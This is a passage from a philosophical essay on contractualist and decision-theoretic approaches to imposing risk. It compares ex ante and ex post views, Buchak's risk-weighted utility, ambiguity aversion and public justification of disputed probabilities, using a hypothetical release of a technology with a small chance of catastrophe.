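It seems better to rank the Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and to give a complaint to "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be. In Guns this person dies with probability 63%, so they have 63% of a complaint against death. The second worst-off person has 26% and the third has 8%. If one keeps going down the list, the percentages add up to one expected death. The approaches then use these probabilities of death to measure the strongest Californian complaint:

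| Case | Ex ante, by what is known of each individual (Frick) | Ex ante, by chance (Steuwer) | Ex post, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | Certain | Certain |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | Certain |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 63% |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |

A certain death outweighs the loss of Bob's leg, but a 1 in 40 million risk of death does not. Frick's approach therefore seems to allow the government to save Bob's leg in all four cases, while Steuwer's forbids it only in Dust. Otsuka thinks the government should spare the Californians in both Dust and Wheel.

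Gas is awkward for an ex post contractualist because two attractive ideas conflict. One is the discounting that made sense of Guns. The other is what Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which says that if two policies have the same expected losses, it shouldn't matter how the losses are spread across the possible outcomes. Its rationale is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too. If the government must protect the Californians in Wheel and Guns, it must then protect them in Gas. But in Gas everyone lives or everyone dies, so even the worst-off Californian's complaint is discounted to a 1 in 40 million chance of death. The Californians' side outweighs Bob's leg only if their forty million tiny complaints are added together, and a contractualist who allows that has to explain why the football fans' complaints can't be added up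 against Jones in the Transmitter Room.

Victor Tadros would give up equal treatment. Steuwer reports that Tadros compares a policy that is certain to kill one person with a policy that has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing two. Tadros prefers the less certain policy, because he thinks there is special reason to avoid a definite death. But this implies that we have less reason to prevent a second death than a first, and it's hard to see how anyone who claims to respect each person separately could explain that to the second victim.

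One could also say that a risk of death, however small, is a different kind of complaint from missing some football, so only risks of death can be added together and weighed against Bob's leg. Steuwer replies that an ex ante contractualist could say the same about Wheel, which would leave much less reason to adopt the ex post view. The suggestion also gives tiny risks too much importance. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two people, but saving one of them involves calling an ambulance, which might run somebody over. The suggestion would require the rescuer to save the other person just to avoid that minute risk, which seems wrong.

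Another difficulty is that the verdict can depend on who makes the decision. In Steuwer's Water case, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the state decides, the probability that someone dies is 63%, and an ex post contractualist may have to forbid the chemical. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the probability is only about 1.1%, which may be low enough to permit it. Every county could then add the chemical even though the state could not, and each resident would face the same risk either way. A regulator who used this version of the ex post view would give companies a reason to launch their products one county at a time.

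Ex ante contractualists have a good defence of their verdict on Wheel. No Californian could justifiably have refused a 1 in 40 million risk if accepting it would save Bob's leg. We expect people to call an ambulance for an injured stranger even though the ambulance might skid into them. Steuwer argues that someone who would have been required to take the risk for Bob's sake can't complain when the government takes it on their behalf. Their verdict on Gas is harder to accept, because it allows a slight risk to the lives of an entire state for the sake of one man's leg. If the loss of a whole society is worse than forty million separate deaths, contractualists would have to explain why in some other way, because no one person can make that complaint on their own behalf.

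The invented release resembles Gas, because a catastrophe would harm everyone together. Ben's complaint is therefore 50p whether one looks at his prospects or at the worst-off person in each outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument has no force in such cases, where everyone's fortunes rise and fall together. With full information, the company would release the system if it was safe and withhold it if it wasn't, so it can't work out in advance which choice it would make with that information. The two camps therefore mostly agree about this kind of catastrophe, and the answer depends almost entirely on p.

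### Whose ignorance counts?

Frick treats the probabilities in his cases as credences. In a variant of Mass Vaccination, the vaccine is certain to fail for some children because of their genes, but identifying them would require a very expensive test. Frick thinks the government may use the vaccine because it can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help them, given reasonable limits on what anyone can spend to find out more about their particular case.

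Rüger argues that knowing the victims' names should make no difference. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and know that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000, but a computer fault has destroyed the record of which ones. Another vaccine will fail for a different 1,000, also unknown. The government picks one of the two vaccines at random. Before the injections begin, technicians recover the names of the children whom the chosen vaccine won't protect. Switching would only leave a different 1,000 unprotected. If learning the names gives the government no reason to switch, it is hard to see why losing them should have weakened anyone's complaint.

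Steuwer's objective ex ante contractualism still discounts complaints by probability, but it uses the objective chance of harm, so our ignorance of who will suffer doesn't weaken anyone's complaint. The president could address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" without knowing who that is, Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, or whichever Californian turns out to die. The description and the name each pick out one person before the decision, and knowing the name makes no moral difference. The last phrase picks out different people depending on how events go, so in Wheel it doesn't yet refer to anyone in particular. Steuwer concludes that the victim in Dust has a full complaint against death, while in Wheel forty million people each have a tiny complaint.

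In one example, a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but she does not know who has which. If she considers each patient by name, both have a 50% chance of having x, so their interests seem to coincide. But she knows that a treatment that is better for one may be worse for the other. Steuwer thinks she should take this conflict into account even though she cannot tell which patient has which disease.

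The case is a variation on one by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incomplete because whether an option improves everyone's prospects can depend on how we describe people, for example as "Deborah and Eric" or as "the patient with x and the patient with y". If an option only has to be better for everyone under some description, the principle becomes a version of utilitarianism. The paper favours requiring it to be better under every description, which would stop the doctor from claiming that a treatment is in both patients' interests just because she doesn't know their diagnoses.

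Steuwer says that the victim in Dust is doomed while the victim in Wheel is luckless, and illustrates the difference with a story about a wartime air base. Anatol Rapoport told the story as true but could not vouch for it. Pilots at the base had a 25% chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would survive. The base rejected the plan, although it would have cut the death rate from 75% to 50%. Even if nobody knew which planes had too little fuel, so that each pilot's credence that he would die was 50%, the plan would still seem objectionable, because some pilots would take off with no chance of surviving. Frick's view may imply that this version of the plan is acceptable, and an ex post view that counts expected deaths certainly does.

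For the same reason, Steuwer would treat two vaccines with the same rate of fatal side effects differently if one killed through random mutations and the other through a genetic predisposition. A regulator couldn't determine which kind of complaint it has to answer from a clinical trial that reports only the rate.

The objective view also faces a problem. If the laws of physics determine everything, there might seem to be no chances other than zero and one, so every victim would have been certain to suffer harm. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe events. A coin flipped with a force of between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons may always land heads, but nobody can choose to flip it that precisely. People can only choose to flip the coin, and at that level of description either result has a real chance of occurring. On this account, road deaths and building accidents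 are matters of chance, so the objective view can permit driving and construction.

Larger numbers make the view harder to accept. Suppose the roulette wheel released ten balls and killed ten Californians. Many people would sacrifice Bob's leg to prevent that. They would also save Bob's leg before sparing everyone in California a two-month limp. But they would vaccinate California against a disease that causes such a limp, even if the vaccine carried a 1 in 4 million risk of death and so killed about ten people. These preferences are circular. Steuwer breaks the circle by denying that the government must save the ten people in the roulette case, since each Californian faced a risk of only 1 in 4 million. He accepts that the contractualist answer must be overridden at some number of deaths, but does not say what that number is.

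### When nobody knows the chances

In Dust and Wheel, the government knows how the danger works, but the makers of a new technology may not. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it has a hidden design flaw, and no chance otherwise. The company's evidence supports a credence of 10% that the flaw exists, so the company's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

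At that probability, Ben's complaint is 0.25, which is weaker than Ana's. But if complaints depend on objective chance, Ben's is either 2.5 or zero. Ana would expect to lose 1.55 units if the system has the flaw and to gain 1 if it doesn't. The objective view gives a clear answer in either case, but the company doesn't know whether the system has the flaw.

The company can't act on the true chance, because it doesn't know what that is. Steuwer wants a theory that can guide choices, and says that it must therefore depend on the evidence people have. Nor can the company always assume the flaw is there, since this would rule out almost any new technology that might have one. The natural solution is to weight Ben's two possible complaints by the credence in each, 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0, which again gives 0.25. Someone who starts by discounting complaints only by chance therefore ends up discounting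 them by credence as well when the chances are unknown.

The objective view still helps by showing that 0.5% combines chance with a question that further research might answer. If a cheap test could reveal the flaw, the company should run it before release, because the result would show whether Ben or Ana has the stronger complaint. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that if Teresa could easily find out what a medicine would do to each boy and didn't, she couldn't defend her choice by pointing out that neither boy's guardian knew. Frick's condition about reasonable limits on the cost of information seems to have the same implication. So although these philosophers disagree about how ignorance affects complaints, they could all agree that a company can't weaken Ben's complaint by avoiding inexpensive tests.

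We still need to decide whose credence should determine how much an objection is discounted. This question hardly arises in most of these cases, because they stipulate the probabilities, but it would arise for a real release. The best candidate is the one Scanlon's account of reasonable belief already suggested, a credence that the available evidence supports, as long as that evidence includes what the company could reasonably have gathered. If we used the company's own credence, an unreasonably optimistic engineer could eliminate Ben's complaint just by being sure that nothing will go wrong. Using Ben's credence is no better, because he might be terrified for no good reason, or wrongly confident because an advertisement reassured him.

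### A gun and a box

In all the cases so far, the people who might suffer definitely exist. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, considers a choice in which one of them might not exist. You must either fire a revolver at a person in front of you (Gun) or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person (Box). The revolver has one bullet in its six chambers, and someone has already spun the cylinder. Each option has an expected death toll of 1/6, so equal treatment implies that you could toss a coin to decide.

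Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because contractualism is about justifying our conduct to actual people. The person facing the gun has what Zameska calls a definite standpoint, because we are certain that he exists. The standpoint of the person in the box is indefinite, because the box may be empty. If the box is occupied, the two complaints are equally strong and either choice is justifiable. If it is empty, as it is five times in six, firing the gun endangers a real person for no one's benefit. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable whether or not someone is inside, while firing the gun is justifiable only if someone is. Someone who tossed a coin to decide would fire at a real person to spare an empty box in 5/12 of cases.

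This argument includes what might be in the box but leaves out what might be in the chamber. Together they give four possibilities. With probability 1/36, the chamber is loaded and the box is occupied, so the choices tie. With probability 5/36, the chamber is loaded and the box is empty, so destroying the box is better. With probability 5/36, the chamber is empty and the box is occupied, so firing the gun is better. With probability 25/36, neither choice kills anyone. The choices are symmetrical, so destroying an occupied box to protect someone from an unloaded chamber seems as hard to justify to the victim as shooting someone to protect an empty box.

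Zameska could reply that the person facing the gun has a complaint in every case, while an empty box never contains anyone who could complain. That's true, and the person can object to having a revolver fired at him even if the chamber is empty. But this complaint is about exposure to a risk, like Smith's in the Russian roulette example. It is much weaker than the complaint about death that Zameska's argument relies on, and it may not be enough to break the tie.

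The priority for definite standpoints is also hard to accept when the numbers differ. If the box had a one in six chance of containing a hundred people, destroying it would kill almost 17 people in expectation, compared with 1/6 of a person for the gun. Zameska's view still seems to favour destroying the box. Zameska replies that contractualism has trouble with large numbers even without uncertainty, and that equal treatment doesn't apply because the expected losses are no longer equal. Both points are fair, but neither makes the result easier to believe.

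Even so, it seems right to me, at least for contractualists, that equal statistical losses need not be equally justifiable. Dust and Wheel support this claim better than Gun and Box do. Dust and Wheel both have an expected loss of one life, but only in Dust would the policy leave a person with no chance of survival. The pilots' case goes further, since the plan that most people reject would have saved lives overall. A utilitarian will say that these reactions are mistaken and that the base should have adopted the plan.

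Zameska also suggests discounting a complaint by the probability that anyone exists to make it, which would help with a gap in Steuwer's view. Imagine a version of Dust in which scientists think there is only a one in six chance that any Californian has the fatal predisposition. "The Californian with the predisposition" may then refer to nobody, and Steuwer's speech might have no audience. On Zameska's suggestion, the government would give the complaint against death one sixth of its full weight. Ben's complaint against the release would not be discounted in this way, because he certainly exists, whether or not the system has a flaw. The one sixth is itself a credence, so the government would have to be able to defend it to anyone who might turn out to have the predisposition.

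## What should be done when the evidence supports a range of probabilities?

Even after running every test it can afford, a company may know only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. In the hypothetical release, where each user gains 1 unit if it succeeds and everyone loses 50 in a catastrophe, releasing is a good bet at the low end of that range and a bad one at the high end. The company still has to decide, on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk it mostly doesn't know, whether to release. Philosophers and economists have studied this kind of problem mainly through a thought experiment about justice.

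### Choosing without knowing who you are

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people would organise a society if they didn't know which person in it they would be. He called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. People choosing this way can't favour themselves, so they should be able to defend their choice to everyone. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, but he and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it, partly because they disagreed about probabilities.

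In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) compares the two with an example. Under Policy X, 20% of people scrape by with a well-being of 1, 50% are at 4, 29% are at 6 and 1% are at 7. Policy Y puts everyone at 4.

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each person and maximises expected utility. Policy X's expected utility is 4.01, narrowly the highest, so the chooser picks it. The chooser can tell the worst-off people that their interests counted as much as anyone else's.

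Rawls's chooser has no basis for assigning probabilities and uses maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst position is 1 under Policy X and 4 under Policy Y, so the chooser picks Policy Y. The chooser can tell the worst-off people that someone would have been even worse off under Policy X. Rawls recommended maximin only when people also care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and when the other options could turn out much worse than that minimum.

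Under Harsanyi's approach, the expected gain from release is 1 − 51p, as in the earlier calculation, and the break-even point is 1.96%. Under maximin, only the worst outcome of each choice counts, which is a loss of 50 if the company releases the system and 0 if it withholds it. Maximin therefore forbids release whenever the probability of that loss is above zero, even if it is one in a billion.

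Harsanyi's equal chances of being each person don't help determine p, though. Buchak, who adopts them, uses them to give everyone's interests equal weight, not to make a claim about evidence. Whether a system has a dangerous flaw is a question of fact, and fairness is no reason to assign it a probability of 50%. If a catastrophe would hit everyone, learning which person you are would also tell you little about your prospects, because the uncertainty that matters is about the technology.

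In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) disputes even the equal chances, pointing out that people behind the veil could use them only if they knew how many people would end up in each social position under each principle of justice. That depends on technology, labour markets and individual preferences, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know it. Buchak has replied that if we did discover the sizes of the social classes, there would be no reason to hide them, because knowing them wouldn't bias anyone. Weithman answers that Rawls wanted the basic principles of justice not only to be impartial but also to hold for people simply as moral persons, so they shouldn't depend on one society's circumstances.

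That is a good reason to exclude such facts when choosing basic principles, but not when deciding about one technology in one society. Weithman accepts that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions. The worry about information still applies, because a company that relies on a probability needs evidence for it, even if its intentions are impartial.

### Giving the worse outcomes more weight

Buchak takes a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. On her theory, a rational person can care more about what happens in the worse outcomes than their probabilities alone would suggest. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, and write Pₖ for the probability of getting outcome k or better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

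REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it. The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. If r is zero for every probability below 1, the formula gives maximin.

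Buchak applies this to someone deciding whether to leave a dull job worth 4 for a start-up, with the same values and probabilities as Policy X. With r(x) = x², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so this person stays in the job. Buchak considers that choice perfectly rational, even though the start-up has the higher expected utility.

The same function changes the verdict on the release. Suppose p is 1%. The worst outcome is −50, and there is a 99% chance of doing better than that by 51 units:

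ordinary expected utility = −50 + 0.99 × 51 = 0.49

risk-weighted expected utility = −50 + 0.99² × 51 = −50 + 0.9801 × 51 ≈ −0.015

The release goes from a fairly good bet to a marginally bad one, and the break-even probability falls from 1.96% to about 0.985%. Squaring 0.99 has exactly the same effect here as keeping the original weights and raising p from 1% to 1.99%. For a rare catastrophe, this attitude to risk has roughly the same effect as doubling the probability.

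A company may be free to decide how cautious to be with its own money, but the release puts other people at risk. Buchak gives the example of choosing a treatment for an acquaintance's sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave moderate pain at worst. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, it seems you should choose ice. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, which generalises this, you should choose for someone using their own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

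Buchak's reason is close to contractualism. You are justified in choosing an option for somebody else if and only if no reasonable person could reject it as too risky. It is not enough that most people would take the risk. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, where learning that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate.

"Within reason" excludes the person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident, but it is hard to quantify. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the consequences as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable, which corresponds to r(0.5) = 1/6.

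This limit does little to settle how to treat rare catastrophes. If r is a power of x that passes through that point, the exponent is about 2.58 and the break-even probability is about 0.76%. If r consists of two straight lines that meet at the same point, the break-even probability is 1.18%. Both functions treat an even bet the same way, but a release with p = 1% would be impermissible under the first and permissible under the second. To follow Buchak's principle, a company would need to know how cautious people may reasonably be about improbable disasters in particular.

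### The most cautious person or the average one?

The shoulder example involves one person, who would get both the benefit and the harm. The release affects Ana, who will use the system, and Ben, who won't. If Ana is known to be happy with the risk and Ben isn't, the company can't act on both attitudes in a single decision. Adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude protects Ben, but Ana then loses something because of an attitude she doesn't share.

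Tobey Scharding's *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021) argues that existing contractualist accounts of risk ignore how much people differ in the risks they are willing to take, so some people could reasonably reject the limits these accounts set. As a compromise, it proposes that a business should work out the population's average risk preference and impose only risks that fall within it.

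Suppose we measure people's preferences by the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept for the benefits of the release. If half the population would accept 2% and the other half 0.2%, the average is 1.1%, so a release with a 1% risk is permissible under a limit set by the average. The company can tell each person that their attitude had the same influence on the limit as everyone else's. But half the population would then face five times the risk they were willing to take. If their caution is reasonable, Buchak's principle supports them.

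An average is also sensitive to a few extreme people. If 99% of the population would accept a 0.2% risk and the remaining 1% would accept any risk, the average is about 1.2%. A contractualist would have trouble explaining to the cautious majority why the reckless 1% should raise the limit sixfold. The median would avoid this problem, but not the one about cautious minorities.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, suggests something in between. Two friends are roped together on a misty mountain, and the leader, who enjoys risk, knows that the other would turn back. It seems wrong for the leader to continue to the summit, but fine for a cautious leader to take both of them down. So the attitudes of more cautious people seem to deserve extra weight. Pettigrew doubts, however, that one very cautious person should decide for a whole population. This seems right,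 but it doesn't give the company a formula.

Scharding's proposal and Buchak's principle both concern how much risk to accept at a given probability. Neither determines which probability in the range to use.

### From a range to a decision

Return to the evidence that supports anything from 0.1% to 5%. Under ordinary expected utility, four ways of dealing with the range give these results:

| Way of using the range | Equivalent probability | Expected gain | Verdict |
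|---|---|---|---|
| Worst probability | 5% | −1.55 | Withhold |
| Ordinary midpoint | 2.55% | −0.30 | Withhold |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.71% | 0.64 | Release |
| Mixture with a quarter of the weight on the worst | 1.33% | 0.32 | Release |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the worst-probability rule, which compares options by their lowest expected utility in the range. The rule is much less extreme than maximin, though people often confuse the two. If the range were 0.1% to 1.5%, the lowest expected gain would be 0.235 and the rule would permit the release, which maximin never does.

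*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes maximin's appeal to regulators who can imagine bad outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and mentions artificial intelligence as a possible case. The law article *Maximin* argues that the rule is generally bad regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being. It allows some exceptions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating that worst case.

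One problem with the worst-probability rule is that it considers only the top of the range. It treats evidence that supports anything from 0.1% to 5% the same as evidence that supports 4.9% to 5%. People can therefore stop a release by getting one alarming estimate accepted as reasonable, or permit it by getting that estimate excluded, so the dispute shifts from how cautious to be to who belongs on the panel.

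The two midpoints in the table differ, so a midpoint is less neutral than it looks. Using the ordinary midpoint assumes that both ends of the range are equally likely, and nobody has good grounds for that assumption when the range is ambiguous. A company that uses a midpoint has chosen a prior probability over the possible chances and should defend that prior.

The mixture makes the choice explicit. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, and Pettigrew describes a version that applies the weights to the expected utilities under different possible chances. In this case the release goes ahead if the weight on the worst probability is below about 38%. For someone who also squares probabilities in Buchak's way, the threshold drops to about 18%. Ben can at least see the weight and ask why it isn't higher, although the rule doesn't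 determine what it should be.

Pettigrew thinks that choosing a probability can itself impose a risk on others. He starts with W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who talks himself into believing that an old ship is safe and then sends it to sea full of emigrants. The shipowner is plainly at fault because he ignores his doubts. In Pettigrew's harder case, someone starts with an unusual but rational prior, updates it properly, and becomes confident that a vaccine is dangerous. She destroys a stock of it, and two people die who would otherwise have lived. Pettigrew thinks her credence may be rational but acting on it is still wrong, because the people affected would not have taken the same risk of believing something false.

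By the same argument, a company's 0.1% could be a rational credence and still be the wrong one to use. A low estimate gambles on the optimistic reading of the evidence, and Ben bears the harm if that reading is wrong. The argument also applies to alarming estimates. The person in Pettigrew's example causes harm by being too confident of a danger, and a regulator who keeps a useful medicine off the market because of an eccentric 5% risk estimate could make the same mistake.

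### Is it reasonable to prefer known chances?

*Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson, 2019) describes two coins. The first has landed heads in exactly half of a very large number of tosses. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You win $10 if the coin you bet on lands heads. Your credence in heads should be one half for each coin, but many people would pay more to bet on the first. This preference for known chances is called ambiguity aversion, and experiments have found it in a large share of students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

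Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. Someone who is risk averse about money dislikes a wider spread of possible amounts around the same average, and someone who is ambiguity averse dislikes a wider spread of possible chances. The first coin's chance of heads is certainly 0.5, while the second coin's is either 0 or 1. If Stefánsson is right, Buchak's principle implies something her own theory can't yield, that people choosing for others should assume the most ambiguity-averse attitude within reason, as well as the most risk-avoidant one.

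Her theory can't explain a preference for a known chance over an uncertain one. If one release has a known 1% chance of catastrophe and another has a chance of either 0.1% or 1.9%, with both equally likely, the overall probability is 1% for each, so both have a risk-weighted value of −0.015. Stefánsson uses a theory developed with Richard Bradley in which people can value chances in themselves. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 0 to 0.5 can then be worth more than raising it from 0.5 to 1, and someone who values chances this way will prefer the release with the known chance.

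Ambiguity aversion is common, but that doesn't show it is reasonable. Stefánsson notes that some decision theorists consider it irrational, and that Marc Fleurbaey thinks it may be permissible in someone's own affairs but not in judging what is best for society. People can also easily confuse ambiguity aversion with wanting to wait for more information. If research could soon reveal whether the chance is 0.1% or 1.9%, even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser might delay the second release, because at some stakes the answer could change the decision.

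In *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty* (2018), Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve argue that decision-makers may give something up to avoid severe uncertainty, and they combine this caution with a concern for equality. The two aims sometimes conflict. A policy that will harm either everybody or nobody treats people equally but leaves the total harm very uncertain, while a policy that is certain to harm one half of the population or the other removes that uncertainty but guarantees inequality. In *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty* (2021), Voorhoeve applies the combined view to climate change and new pandemics, and concludes that policymakers have especially strong reasons to guard against misfortune, both for individuals and for society as a whole.

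### When one person's loss is another's gain

An impartial planner can't easily adopt this attitude in every case. Suppose a planner must give 10 units to either Ana or Ben by tossing either a fair coin or the coin with two identical sides. With either coin, Ana wins on heads and Ben on tails. If both are ambiguity averse, both prefer the fair coin. But whichever coin the planner tosses, exactly one of them will get 10 units. If it doesn't matter who gets them, the two methods lead to equally good results in every possible case, and it is hard to see how either could be better overall.

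Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, proves a general result of this kind. Its conditions include indifference to who gets what, and the principle that one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world. They also include a requirement to respond to what is good for individuals, in a form weak enough to allow concern for equality. Together these conditions rule out any sensitivity to ambiguity, as well as attitudes like the one behind Buchak's r(x) = x². Anyone who wants to keep those attitudes has to reject at least one of the conditions, even though they seem harmless.

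Buchak's theory has the same kind of problem even when all the probabilities are known. The version she defends for distributing benefits gives more weight to worse-off people, just as a cautious individual gives more weight to worse outcomes. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) considers a case where the distribution is uncertain too. Cat and Dan face two equally likely states. Prospect C gives them 32 each in one state, and gives Cat 56 and Dan 24 in the other. Prospect D gives Cat 32 and Dan 28 in one state, and Cat 60 and Dan 32 in the other.

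Nebel gives the worse of two outcomes three times the weight of the better one. By that measure, D is better than C for both Cat (39 against 38) and Dan (29 against 26). But a planner might first evaluate each possible distribution, giving the worse-off person three times the weight, and then give the worse distribution three times the weight of the better one. C then scores 32 and D scores 31.5, so the planner picks C even though both people have reason to reject it. This is awkward for a theory meant to justify choices to each person. Measuring each person's prospects first avoids this result, but Nebel shows that it sometimes selects an option certain to produce a worse distribution.

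Mogensen makes a related objection, using an example in which Afryea and Beom-seok can either have 5 units each or toss a coin for 11. With r(x) = x², the coin toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both prefer the 5 units. Yet the total is certain to be 11 if they toss the coin and 10 if they don't, so anyone who respects their attitudes to risk has to accept a smaller total for sure. Mogensen adds that when a choice affects who will exist, as it does for distant future generations, no known way of adding up people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results.

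These are serious problems for Buchak's theory as a general account of fairness. They matter much less for the catastrophe in the invented release, because nobody gains from it while others lose. A catastrophe gives Ana −50 instead of 1 and gives Ben, who gains nothing from the system, −50 instead of 0. Their total is −100 with a catastrophe and 1 without one, and Ana never does worse than Ben. If we use the same function r for both, their combined value is −100 + 101r(1 − p), whether we add up their outcomes first or measure each person's prospects first. Bradley's conflict is also less pressing here, because the uncertainties in a shared catastrophe don't cancel out to give a certain total, as they do in the example with the two coins. A planner could therefore be cautious about uncertain totals without caring which coin decides between Ana and Ben. The planner would have to override Ana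 and Ben's preference about the coins, and so would give up part of Bradley's requirement to respond to what is good for individuals.

A real release would also have ordinary winners and losers, such as people who lose their jobs to a system that makes other people richer. The objections apply in full to that part of the decision.

### Counting caution twice

A company can be cautious by using a pessimistic probability or by setting a strict limit. If it does both, it may withhold a system that either precaution alone would have allowed. Suppose its best estimate of p is 0.7% and the top of the reasonable range is 1.5%. The ordinary limit is the break-even point of 1.96%, and the strict limit, from r(x) = x², is 0.985%. The pessimistic estimate is below the ordinary limit, and the best estimate is below the strict one, so either precaution alone would allow the system. But the pessimistic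 estimate exceeds the strict limit, so Ana goes without the system if the company uses both.

Ana could object that the company has counted the same worry twice. Whether she is right depends on why it took each precaution. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak separates two reasons for concentrating on worst cases. One is ambiguity about the probabilities, which might lead us to act as if they were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when we know how likely they are. If the company uses 1.5% because it doesn't know the chance, and the lower limit because catastrophes deserve extra weight, it has a separate reason for each precaution and can give Ana both. Stefánsson's argument supports this combination. But if the company lowered the limit because estimates of p are unreliable, also using 1.5% counts the same uncertainty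 twice.

Buchak thinks giving extra weight to bad outcomes is the better basis for precaution. That view favours leaving the probability estimate unchanged and making the limit more cautious. Pettigrew takes a similar approach in a different setting. He lets people's attitudes to risk shape their prior credences, then has them update on evidence with a risk-neutral rule, because they have already taken risk into account.

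Caution hidden inside an estimate is also hard to control. If a model has five steps and an engineer doubles the risk at each one, the final figure is 32 times too high. A best estimate of 0.1% becomes 3.2%, well above even the ordinary limit, although no single adjustment looks excessive. Pessimistic figures also make comparisons unreliable. A regulator who uses the top of the range for a new system but a best estimate for the older one it would replace may keep the more dangerous system in use.

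Some upward adjustments correct an estimate rather than add caution. If a company's past estimates have usually been too low, or if it has a financial interest in a low one, raising its figure may make it more accurate. A regulator can make that correction and still apply a strict limit without counting caution twice. To tell corrections from safety margins, Ana and Ben would need to see the company's best estimate, the range around it, and each adjustment, with the reason for it. If Ana saw only a single figure of 1.5%, she could not tell whether the company believes it or has added a safety margin, and she could not check whether the limit already includes the same margin.

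## Can a probability be publicly justified when reasonable people disagree about the facts?

Suppose Ana and Ben have seen the company's best estimate, its range and every adjustment, and they still disagree. Ana finds the engineers' evidence convincing and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5%. Ben listens to specialists who distrust the engineers' tests, and puts it at 3%. They agree about everything else, including how to weigh her lost benefit against his risk. Both would allow the release at 0.5% and reject it at 3%, because at 3% the risk would outweigh the benefit even for Ana. If the government has to decide, can it act on either figure and still justify its decision to both of them?

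Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, argues that when a law depends on a disputed fact, the state must justify that fact to the people who deny it, because it is coercing them. Philosophers who defend public justification have mostly worried about disagreements over religion and morality, and have assumed that experts can supply the facts. Bellolio rejects this assumption because people's factual beliefs are often part of their whole outlook, and citizens disagree about whom to trust as well as about how to live. Ana and Ben are a good example, since they disagree only about p.

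### Rawls's rule about science

Rawls wanted citizens with different religions and philosophies to settle the most important political questions on terms they could all accept. He thought they should argue from public reasons, which don't depend on any one group's religion or philosophy. They also need facts, because they can't work out which chemicals to ban from a principle about protecting health alone. For facts, Rawls allowed them to rely on common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in Badano 2025, *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*).

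Rawls meant this requirement for judges, legislators, candidates and voters, not for university scientists doing their work, and he applied it mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, side with philosophers who extend it to all coercive policy, which would include a decision to license or ban a technology.

Rawls didn't explain what makes a conclusion controversial. If disagreement among the public is enough, any group that campaigns against a well-established finding can get it excluded. If only disagreement among scientists counts, the rule still excludes any specific value of p that experts dispute. For the hypothetical release, that would leave only the raw test results and the claim that p is between 0.1% and 5%. Ana and Ben can both accept those, but they aren't enough to decide whether to go ahead.

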